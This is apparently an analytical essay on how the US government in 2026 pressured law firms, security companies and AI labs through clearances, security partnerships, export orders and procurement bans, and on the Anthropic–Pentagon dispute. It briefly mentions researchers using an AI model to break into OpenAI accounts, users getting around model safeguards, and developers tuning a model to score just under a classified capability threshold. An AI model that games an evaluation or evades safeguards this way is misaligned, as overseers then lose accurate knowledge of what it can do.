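On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop all four of its appeals over the law firm executive orders. It reversed itself the next day without explanation and filed its brief on March 6. The court let the appeals continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

In its brief, the department argued that the orders were within the president's prerogative and that judges cannot tell a president what to say, how to handle clearances, or whether to have agencies investigate illegal discrimination. It also objected that the lower courts had struck down every section without considering how agencies might lawfully apply it. That objection is serious for some clauses, since agencies already have the power to enforce civil rights law. It is weaker for the contracting clause,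 because Perkins Coie lost clients over it before any agency could apply it narrowly.

Three judges heard the case on May 14, 2026. Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026) quotes Paul Clement, who represented the firms, as saying that lawyers cannot serve clients properly "while walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals". Abhishek Kambli, for the government, said that the district judges had disliked the orders' content and ignored precedent on the president's authority over clearances. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reports that he also argued that the Constitution does not protect a firm's decision to hire lawyers who, in the president's view, had behaved improperly.

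Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearances of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Kambli agreed that no court could review such revocations, and said the remedies would be impeachment, elections or a new law. *DOJ asserts broad power in BigLaw executive order appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Kambli took the same position on revocations based on someone's race or religion, or on their refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

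The answer about race, though it sounds extreme, follows fairly directly from *Lee*, in which the same court refused to hear a claim of racial discrimination. If judges may not ask about race, they have no obvious ground for asking about bribes. The firms' best reply is that *Lee* involved a dispute about the officials' motives, whereas Trump had put his reasons in writing.

All three judges asked about the lower courts' decision to restore clearances as well as block the orders, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The court had not ruled by mid-November. On November 19, Simson (2026) reported in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* that Clement thought the government might go to the Supreme Court, especially if the appeals judges disagreed with one another.

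They could revive the clearance clauses and leave the other penalties blocked. The four firms would then probably keep their clients and lose a little specialized work.

### Mark Zaid

A clearance matters much more to Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents people in national security cases, including the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Without a clearance, a lawyer cannot read the classified parts of such a client's case.

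In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove the clearances of Zaid and several other prominent people. Zaid sued in May, calling the action political retribution. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Judge Amir Ali ruled for him in December and that the government restored his clearance. Ali's ruling still allows agencies to act against Zaid through their normal procedures, for reasons unrelated to Trump's order.

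The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeal on the same day as the law firms' cases. Kambli argued that revoking Zaid's clearance, like revoking the firms', was a constitutional exercise of presidential authority. Zaid cannot use Howell's main distinction, because Trump named him individually. His lawyer, Abbe Lowell, relied on the absence of any process, since Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, and agencies were carrying out a decision the president had already made.

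If the court accepts that argument, the win may be narrow. Agencies could comply with the ruling by giving the next person a statement of reasons and a hearing before revoking the clearance. Those steps would slow a president who wanted to punish a critic, and they might expose a weak case. But *Lee* would apply again once the agency decided on the merits.

### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

The case of SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, is the closest thing to a test of how much leverage clearances give the government on their own. Its executive Chris Krebs had run CISA, the federal agency that protects civilian networks and election systems, until Trump fired him in November 2020 for vouching for the security of that year's election. On April 9, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum that revoked Krebs's clearance, suspended the clearances of staff at organizations associated with him, including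 SentinelOne, and ordered an investigation of his time in government.

Trump's stated defense was that Krebs had abused his office by using the agency to suppress conservative opinions under the pretext of fighting disinformation, and by wrongly denying that the 2020 election had been rigged. Neither charge concerned SentinelOne, which had hired Krebs years after he left the government. The memorandum neither ordered contractors to disclose their dealings with the company nor barred its staff from federal buildings.

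SentinelOne replied the next day that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Its shares fell about 7 percent that day, but the memorandum was not the only cause, because the whole market was dropping over tariffs and the Nasdaq lost about 4 percent. The company's next quarterly results showed revenue up 23 percent from a year earlier. It cut its full-year forecast by about 1 percent and blamed the economy. These results could be consistent with a few customers having become wary, but not with immediate losses like Perkins Coie's.

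Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum. He told colleagues that the decision was his own and that he needed to fight from outside the company. There is no public evidence that SentinelOne asked him to go, but as long as he stayed, coverage of the federal investigation would name the company and its staff would remain under review because of him. SentinelOne promised to cooperate with the review and did not sue, so no court considered whether Trump could punish a company's employees for a colleague's actions in an earlier job.

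### The Qwest claim

Long before these orders, Joseph Nacchio, former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, claimed that the government had punished the company by withholding classified work. Prosecutors charged him with insider trading for selling stock in early 2001 when he knew that Qwest would probably miss its financial targets. He wanted to argue that he had been optimistic because he expected large classified contracts. According to court filings that became public in October 2007, Nacchio refused a request the NSA made at a meeting on February 27, 2001, because he thought it was illegal. He said the agency then denied Qwest work worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

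Some evidence supports him. Qwest already had classified contracts, so expecting more was plausible. James Payne, who had run the company's government business, told investigators that the NSA kept raising the request and that people at Qwest feared that frustrating the NSA would frustrate other agencies too. In 2006 *USA Today* reported that Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' call records when other large telephone companies had agreed.

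There is also substantial evidence against Nacchio's story, which he first raised as a defense to criminal charges. The call-record program that *USA Today* described began after the September 11, 2001 attacks, so Qwest's refusal to join it does not confirm what happened in February. Censors had removed much of the detail from the filings, and none of the published passages shows an official deciding to retaliate. Agencies also turn down bidders for many ordinary reasons. Prosecutors pointed to internal warnings about Qwest's commercial revenue, which had nothing to do with the NSA. The trial judge excluded most of the classified evidence, and a jury convicted Nacchio in April 2007 without hearing the story.

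Qwest probably refused some request, but there is no proof that it lost contracts as a result. Even on Nacchio's account, nobody revoked a clearance. An agency that buys secret services can choose another supplier, and the rejected company may be unable to describe the contract in public, let alone prove why it lost.

### Firms with few cleared staff and firms with many

Losing access to classified information did little direct damage to Perkins Coie or SentinelOne, because only about 1 percent of the law firm's staff held clearances and an even smaller share of SentinelOne's did. But a blanket suspension of clearances at a company that depends on classified contracts would stop all of its classified projects on the same day and put its facility clearance at risk.

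No president has withdrawn a large defense contractor's clearances to punish it, probably in part because doing so would stop the government's own projects. The threat is most credible when a company's secret work matters a great deal to the company but little to the government. Qwest may have been in that position if the NSA could buy the same services elsewhere.

Customers' reactions depended much less on the number of clearances than on the order's other penalties. Perkins Coie's clients left within days because the order threatened their own contracts and kept their lawyers out of meetings. SentinelOne faced no such clause and reported no similar loss of customers. The comparison is imperfect, since a law firm that cannot meet officials loses part of what it sells, while security software keeps working. But it suggests that suspending clearances alone does not drive away many commercial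 customers. The same distinction applies to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which excludes the company's models from military systems and contract work and which the D.C. Circuit upheld in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

A personal attack works best when the target still holds a senior job and the company can manage without them. Krebs left SentinelOne although the clearance withdrawals affected fewer than ten of its employees. Marc Elias and Michael Sussmann, the lawyers Trump had complained about most, had both left Perkins Coie in 2021, so the firm could not respond by parting with them.

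A frontier lab with a handful of cleared staff would, like SentinelOne, be able to lose all its clearances and still sell its models, though it would no longer receive classified warnings and test results. Judges have so far been willing to review orders against whole companies, so a president who wanted to force out one of the lab's executives would do better to have an agency open an ordinary clearance case against that person, citing foreign contacts or careless handling of secrets. Under *Lee*, courts would then probably be unable to review the decision, and the lab's directors would have to decide whether to keep an executive who could not read the government's warnings.

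## Government security help for AI labs in 2026 and the control that comes with it

A frontier lab could still sell its products if officials withdrew its few clearances, as SentinelOne could. But in June 2026 President Trump offered the labs security help that could put people with clearances in essential jobs. He made the offer in a memorandum to the military and intelligence agencies and in an executive order on testing new models. Neither document lets officials run a lab or take its models. Any control would come from the conditions a lab accepts in return for the help.

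### The espionage cases of 2026

AI labs have good reasons to want government help with security. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, had worked at the company since July 2025. According to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*, the company found a thumb-sized device with a microphone on September 30, about two days after someone plugged it into the back of a television. Investigators later found a similar device in Alfozan's bag. The Indian Express, citing a court filing, reports that he had used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A member of the Saudi royal family who was often in touch with him had tried to hire him for an AI business about to start in Saudi Arabia.

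Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Early forensic reviews found no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States in AI. He did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

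The case supports monitoring staff more than it supports government vetting. OpenAI found the device and traced it with its own AI models before calling the FBI. A background check in 2025 would have missed the employee's Saudi contact if that contact began after he was hired.

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In July three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI says its model weights and most sensitive work are stored elsewhere. In October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached Anthropic's Slack channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of the company's models. Anthropic described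 the exposed data as business contacts and basic account records. A major intelligence agency can probably do more than these small firms did.

One way to copy a model without a break-in is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* cites an April White House account of Chinese labs using this technique, sending millions of queries to American models to replicate their abilities.

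The labs can buy a good deal of protection. The Straits Times reports that most counterintelligence jobs at AI and chip firms pay $200,000 to $500,000. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone is on OpenAI's board, and former CIA deputy director David Cohen is on Anthropic's national security council. People like this know how spies recruit, but they cannot lawfully share what their old agencies are learning now without those agencies' permission. A lab that wants current intelligence therefore has to deal with the government.

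### What NSPM-11 offers and what it threatens

The White House offered AI labs security help in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5. Section 4(c) gave the defense secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, attacking models together to find weaknesses, helping to vet staff, protecting data centers, and doing security research that companies could not do alone. Agencies may also give labs the kind of technical support they give defense contractors.

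A company may decline the help, and section 4(c) sets no conditions for one that accepts. The company also cannot insist on the help, because section 4(c) introduces its list with "may". Section 7(c) denies everyone an enforceable right, so a lab could not sue if the threat briefings stopped.

Section 3(b) is harsher. It directs the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. They may do so for default, meaning the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The provision also covers subcontracts, so a lab that supplies the military through another company could lose that business.

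It is hard to know what conduct would qualify, because the policies in section 2 instruct agencies, not companies. They tell agencies to get the newest models without delay, to make sure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or change it materially without the government's approval, and not to use AI to embed ideological bias. A lab's conduct might therefore qualify if it repeatedly held new models back from the military or insisted on being able to shut them down remotely, and an official might object to the values it trains into its models. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, expects these policies to become contract requirements, which would at least give a lab definite terms to accept or refuse.

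Agencies can grant exceptions to section 3(b) for up to a year, including for "threat intelligence sharing." The drafters evidently foresaw that a company could lose its threat briefings along with its contracts. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon might then receive warnings about foreign hackers only while an agency head was willing to approve an exception.

A facility clearance can also let the government both help a lab and pressure it. A company normally gets this clearance only if it needs classified information for a contract. A lab might take a small classified contract mainly so that its security staff could read intelligence. If officials ended that contract under section 3(b), the lab would no longer have a recognized need for classified information. The overseeing agency could then terminate the clearance without finding the lab at fault.

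A lab can avoid this control by keeping the government's security help separate from anything it sells. If its staff qualified for the clearances that the Department of Homeland Security gives people at critical infrastructure companies, officials would have no contract to end, though they could still stop the briefings.

The 120 days ran out on October 3. By early December, the agencies had apparently not announced any partnership under section 4(c), though the memorandum did not require an announcement. Trump also ordered a classified annex, due by early September, and a lab without cleared staff cannot find out whether the annex affects the terms on offer.

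Trump has put Clayton in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates AI policy. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton is also one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships, so a lab that volunteers information about a break-in would be giving it to an official whose task force may recommend making such reports compulsory.

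### The classified benchmark and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on June 2, concerns models that are good at hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Defense Department, none of whom has a veto.

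The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", so officials would get it before even the first selected customers. The developer can also work with officials to choose those customers. Officials sensibly want utilities, rural hospitals and community banks to get strong defensive tools early, but if they help choose who gets a model first, they also influence which companies have to wait.

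The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. The natural reading is that these requirements protect the lab's model while officials have it. But an agency could ask the lab to protect the model to the same standard on its own premises, and the insider-risk requirement could then mean that officials vet the lab's staff.

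The order's main reassurance is section 3(c), which provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A lab can reasonably rely on this as a statement of policy. But it limits only how officials may read section 3, and they keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls they used that same month. The order, like the memorandum, creates no enforceable rights.

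The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished, but it has not published the terms, which would settle some of these points. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the framework is unclassified but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but a smaller developer might have to decide whether to volunteer before seeing the terms.

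*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the testing program and that its deputy director would not say which companies had joined. Access to "all" models would cover much more than the order's category of covered models, and the NSA's director sets the threshold for that category. The deputy director may only have meant that the agency would like every leading developer to volunteer.

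The Commerce Department's AI center, which had agreed with five companies on testing that could include classified environments, has become weaker. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a small office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with a $10 million annual budget and no permanent head. The center has stopped publishing its evaluations, and two unnamed former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this arrangement could bring the center more influence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, sees it as part of an effort to treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy.

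For a lab, the change means fewer outsiders can check a government finding. Other researchers could criticize the center's methods when it published its work. NSPM-11 also rescinded the 2024 Biden memorandum that called for classified tests of models for nuclear risks, so those tests presumably now depend on agreements between agencies and individual labs.

### How a warning makes the lab's own analysis secret

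Most labs would first want a partnership to provide intelligence about the people trying to steal from them. For example, an agency might tell a lab's cleared security chief that a foreign service places its agents through a particular recruitment firm. The lab could then search its records and find eleven applicants and two employees who came through that firm.

The personnel records stay unclassified, since the lab made them without the agency's help. But anyone who saw a list of those thirteen people could work out which firm the agency was watching. The list is therefore derivatively classified, and the security chief must keep it on approved systems and show it only to cleared colleagues who need it, who might not include the head of personnel.

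The lab then moves the two employees off sensitive work, and one of them sues for discrimination. The lab cannot explain in court why it moved them unless the agency agrees. The agency may care more about protecting its source than about the lawsuit, so the lab might have to settle a case it could have won.

The government's leverage grows as the lab relies more on classified tips about attackers. After a year or two, the lab's best information on who attacks it and how might be mostly in classified documents. If the lab then lost its facility clearance, it would have to give up those documents, and staff who had read them still could not discuss them.

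A briefing can keep a company quiet even when the information isn't classified. After the NSA warned in December 2026 that AI companies' discoveries threatened encryption, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing and wrote that it could not give all the details yet, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. There is no evidence that the details were classified, and he may have agreed to wait until users were safer. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its models had found a new theoretical method of attacking the mathematical problems behind some encryption, which it could do without anyone's permission because the discovery was its own.

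A contract cannot waive derivative classification, which a presidential order requires, but it can control what the agency sends. The most useful term would split every warning into an unclassified instruction, such as which accounts to check or which addresses to block, and a classified explanation that the lab could decline to receive. Agencies have a reason to agree, because a warning does not protect anyone if the lab cannot act on it. The split would not work for the recruitment firm, because telling the lab to check the firm's applicants would reveal the secret.

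Before a briefing on a warning like that one, the lab would need a written guide to which parts were secret. It would also need a deadline for the agency to decide what the lab could tell its lawyers or a judge. A lab should also keep some analysts who never receive briefings and who date their work. If the agency later claimed that a conclusion came from its intelligence, the lab could show that its own analysts had reached it first.

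### A threshold that a lab cannot dispute

If the NSA tells a lab that its new model is covered, the lab may not find out why. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the lab might receive a score, a list of skills or only the decision itself. A cleared employee who saw the full results could not discuss them with the engineers who built the model.

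The order attaches no penalty to the designation, but others could use it against a lab. If a lab released a covered model without giving the government its 30 days, and criminals then used the model in a major hack, lawyers and members of Congress would ask why the lab had ignored the warning. The lab's directors would probably foresee this and wait. They would have trouble disputing the designation, because the evidence would be classified and the order provides no appeal.

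The NSA could also lower the threshold to cover more models, and the public would not know. If the agency covered one company's model and not a rival's, the first company could not show that it was treated unfairly.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Developers could train on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and some tasks may depend on flaws that agencies have found in real systems. A developer that knew the exact passing score could also tune a model to fall just short of it. These reasons apply much less to a general description of what a covered model can do. The NNSA faced a similar problem with nuclear questions and wrote a list of indicators that Anthropic's staff could read.

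Outside groups want more openness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that people should have verifiable evidence for high-stakes AI outputs rather than accept them entirely on faith in institutions. The same standard should apply to a verdict from the NSA. A proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Labs would then know the rules, but the proposal would also put independent examiners inside them, in the way that federal supervisors oversee big banks.

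Smaller changes would help a lot. The NSA could give the lab a written, unclassified reason for each designation. It could also retest a changed model within a fixed time, and the model could count as not covered if the agency missed that deadline. The lab could help choose a few cleared experts from outside the agency to review disputed results. The agency could also publish how many models it had tested and how many it had covered. The president could order all of this himself, but he could also reverse it. A dependable right to challenge a designation in court would have to come from Congress.

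### Vetting advice that works as a veto

Officials could influence whom a lab hires without forbidding it to hire anyone. Suppose an agency tells a lab that it has concerns about an applicant but cannot say more. If the lab hires her and someone steals its weights two years later, the directors and the shareholders' lawyers will ask why it ignored the warning. The lab can avoid that risk by rejecting her, and nobody will ever learn whether the warning was sound.

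The official who writes the warning has similar incentives, because missing a spy could end their career, while wrongly flagging an honest engineer has no consequences for them. The lab and the official therefore both have a reason to err toward rejection, and the agency's advice could decide most cases even if nobody in the government wanted control over the lab's hiring.

The applicant would have less protection than with an ordinary background check. When an employer plans to reject someone because of a commercial background report, federal law requires it to show the applicant the report first. NSPM-11 contains no similar rule for government help with vetting, and a classified concern could not be shared with the applicant anyway.

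Foreign researchers would probably attract the most warnings, and most of them could not get clearances to resolve them. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that risk-based vetting would let American labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. That depends on what the agency counts as risk. If a foreign official has contacted a researcher to offer a job, the lab can weigh that specific fact against the person's record and duties. Having relatives in China is much less useful for judging risk, because it is true of a very large number of AI researchers.

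A lab that asks the government to help screen job applicants should ask for facts and refuse recommendations. The agreement could require the agency to give an unclassified reason for each concern, so that the applicant could answer it, and each concern could expire after a year unless the agency renewed it. The lab should not have to report whom it hired, because an agency that tracks those decisions can use them to pressure the lab. The agency could also promise that rejecting its advice would not affect other help, but that promise would be hard to enforce because the agency can slow its briefings without explaining why. The lab could limit the problem by using commercial screening for most jobs and asking the government only about the few people who can copy the model weights.

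### Security plans that directors and auditors cannot read

NSPM-11 also offers joint security research and better protection for data centers. If an agency contributes a classified method of detecting intruders, the drawings and reports that reveal it are classified, even though they describe the lab's own building. Uncleared directors could not read them, and outside auditors could not test that part of the system. Investors would also know less, because the lab's stock-market filings could not describe a weakness that an agency had classified.

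Independent evaluators would face the same barrier. Daily Sabah reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December for outside evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Associated Press notes that the companies can already limit that access. Classified equipment would give them another reason to do so, and an executive who wanted to hide poor security might welcome that reason.

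Classification would do the most harm to employees who want to report a problem. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's security comes from people who spoke to Reuters for a report published in The Indian Express. They described the shared code repository and internal tools that nobody had regularly checked for security flaws. Staff had earlier taken their worries to the board. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced plans for another round of security work. If an agency had classified those weaknesses, the sources would have risked prosecution, and staff could not have explained the problem to directors who lacked clearances.

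The lab can prevent much of this by how it writes its plans. It could keep one complete, unclassified security plan that auditors can test, and put anything the agency contributes in a separate annex. It should accept only classified components that it could replace within a few months. Otherwise it might have to choose between an arrangement it disliked and an unprotected data center.

Some directors and auditors could get clearances, and a lab would be wise to arrange that before it accepted any classified equipment. But the agency would then decide which directors could oversee the company's security, and it could withdraw a director's clearance as easily as an engineer's. Legislation would be better. A law like the one Congress passed in 1980 for nuclear plants' security plans could keep a lab's plans from the public while giving directors, auditors and congressional committees a right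 to see them. It could also protect employees who reported a flaw to any of them.

### Sixty engineers and eight suspensions

The routes above work slowly, but a staffing requirement could work in a day. In a hypothetical example, a lab has 60 engineers who guard its model weights. An agency supplies classified monitoring tools, and the lab agrees that everyone guarding the weights will hold a clearance. Only 40 of the engineers can get one, and most of the other 20 are foreign citizens.

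The lab needs 35 engineers to staff seven posts around the clock. Each post takes five people, because a week has 168 hours and an engineer is on duty for about 34 of them after leave, illness and training. The agency then suspends eight of the engineers' clearances while it looks into foreign contacts, and the lab must cut off their access immediately.

| Situation | Engineers allowed on guard | Margin over the 35 needed |
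|---|---|---|
| No clearance required | 60 | 25 |
| Clearance required | 40 | 5 |
| Clearance required, 8 suspended | 32 | –3 |
| No clearance required, 8 suspended | 60 | 25 |

The lab is now three people short. It can close one of its seven posts, or it can ask each of the remaining 32 people to work about three more hours a week, which they could manage for a month or two. In the short term, the lab is strained but keeps running. The damage would be much worse if the eight included everyone who knew how to manage the encryption keys.

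Six suspensions would have been enough to push the lab below 35, but the main cause of the shortage was the clearance requirement, which had already removed 20 engineers from the rota. The lab had agreed to that requirement before any official suspended anyone.

The lab would need the same government that created the gap to clear any replacements. None of the 20 uncleared engineers qualifies, so the lab would have to hire outsiders and request clearances for them. An official at the agency that runs background checks told DiMolfetta that AI was cutting the checks from months to hours. Faster checks would help a great deal, but someone still has to decide on each clearance.

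Suppose the suspensions came while the lab was refusing to let the military use a new model without certain restrictions. The eight engineers could answer the allegations against them, but the lab would get no hearing, and courts would be unlikely to review the agency's reasons. The suspensions might be entirely justified, but the lab's managers could not tell. Even if no official mentioned the dispute, they might soften their position in case the two were connected.

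The agency could push only so far, because it would be weakening the protection of weights that it wants to keep from China. But it could offer to lend the lab three of its own cleared employees. A lab with an unfilled post would find it hard to refuse, and government employees would then be guarding the weights.

The lab is best protected if guarding the weights doesn't require a clearance. A few cleared people could read the intelligence and pass on unclassified instructions, while all 60 engineers, cleared or not, guarded the weights. An engineer who lost a clearance would then lose only access to the briefings. If the agency insisted on cleared guards, the lab should have at least 43 before agreeing, so it could lose eight and still cover every shift.

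The lab could also ask for a clause that lifts the clearance requirement whenever suspensions reduce the number of cleared guards below 35. This would remove most of what the agency could gain from suspending people. The agency would object that uncleared guards could not work beside its classified tools, so the lab would have to be able to remove the tools and operate without them. A clause limiting suspensions would be much weaker, because the security rules require a company to cut off access as soon as the agency suspends someone, whatever the contract says.

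### Voluntary participation, private ownership and unclassified summaries

Supporters of the offer can answer that it is voluntary. A lab could decline it today and lose only the warnings. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* confirms that the order places no immediate regulatory obligations on developers, though the law firm also thinks it prepares for much closer collaboration. Many cryptographers ignored the NSA's voluntary review in the 1980s and apparently suffered no penalty.

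Leaving later would be much harder than declining now. By then the lab's guards might rely on government tools, the lab might have analyses it had to give back, and the Pentagon might be a customer. The answer is therefore strongest for a lab that settles the terms of leaving before it joins. Those terms would need to include a notice period long enough to replace the tools and a promise that former partners would still receive unclassified warnings.

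The weights remain the lab's property, so officials would need a contract, a court or some other law to take a model or make the lab hand it over. But SILEX belonged to its Australian inventors after 2001, and the US government still decided who could receive its classified parts. Officials could similarly choose who guards a lab's weights while the lab owns them.

Unclassified summaries are the most practical reply. In December 2026 the government urged organizations to move to new encryption standards without explaining everything the AI companies had found, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Apple backed the advice. This worked because the right response was the same for everyone and the standards already existed. But a lab deciding whether to postpone a launch or move an engineer off sensitive work would need to know the reasons for the advice, and the agency writing the summary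 would decide which ones to leave out.

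## Clearance revocation compared with export orders and procurement bans, 2026

The conditions attached to security help would give officials slow, mostly private ways to pressure a lab. In 2026 officials pressured Anthropic quickly and publicly, using powers that do not depend on clearances. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models for most of June, and the Pentagon banned the company's products from military work. Revoking clearances would give officials strong leverage only if it could do something these measures could not.

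### The export order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before releasing two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Mythos 5 was the company's most powerful model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 made that model's abilities available to the public. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department that users could get around the safeguards and misuse the models.

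The order relied on the idea of a deemed export. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer reads controlled code in San Francisco, the employer needs the same license it would need to send the code to India. The usual rule exempts permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum.

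The rule fits a lab's staff much better than its customers. An engineer who works on model weights or training code receives technology in the ordinary sense, but a customer who only asks the model questions never sees the weights or code. The Commerce Department still restricted access to the running models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first major use of export controls directly on AI models instead of hardware such as chips.

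Anthropic defended its safeguards but disabled both models for everyone, Americans included, to be sure of complying. A company can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from, but not the customer's citizenship. Checking every user's citizenship would have taken far longer than switching the models off.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of organizations, reportedly about 100, that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

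In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, The Straits Times). Lutnick also posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, CNA).

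Trump's June 2 order on testing models disclaims mandatory licensing, but it did not prevent Commerce's export order because the disclaimer does not cover the export laws. Lutnick's letter does not give the government a formal veto over Anthropic's next model. But the company knows that Commerce can impose another order overnight, and it has already agreed to discuss future releases.

The government put pressure on OpenAI as well as Anthropic. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

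### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began earlier and has lasted much longer. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov.

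Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

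That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions without human control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

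The Pentagon held that the law should limit military operations and that no supplier should have a veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander could reasonably object to having to make such a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports the administration, argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

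On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms, although the Pentagon could have ended the contract instead. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, and from other agencies. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. At the same meeting, he praised the model's "exquisite capabilities".

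Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that made army boots from using Claude for its accounting.

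The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies dropped or blocked Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had tested Claude for nuclear secrets, paused work it funded that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

### Two designations under two laws

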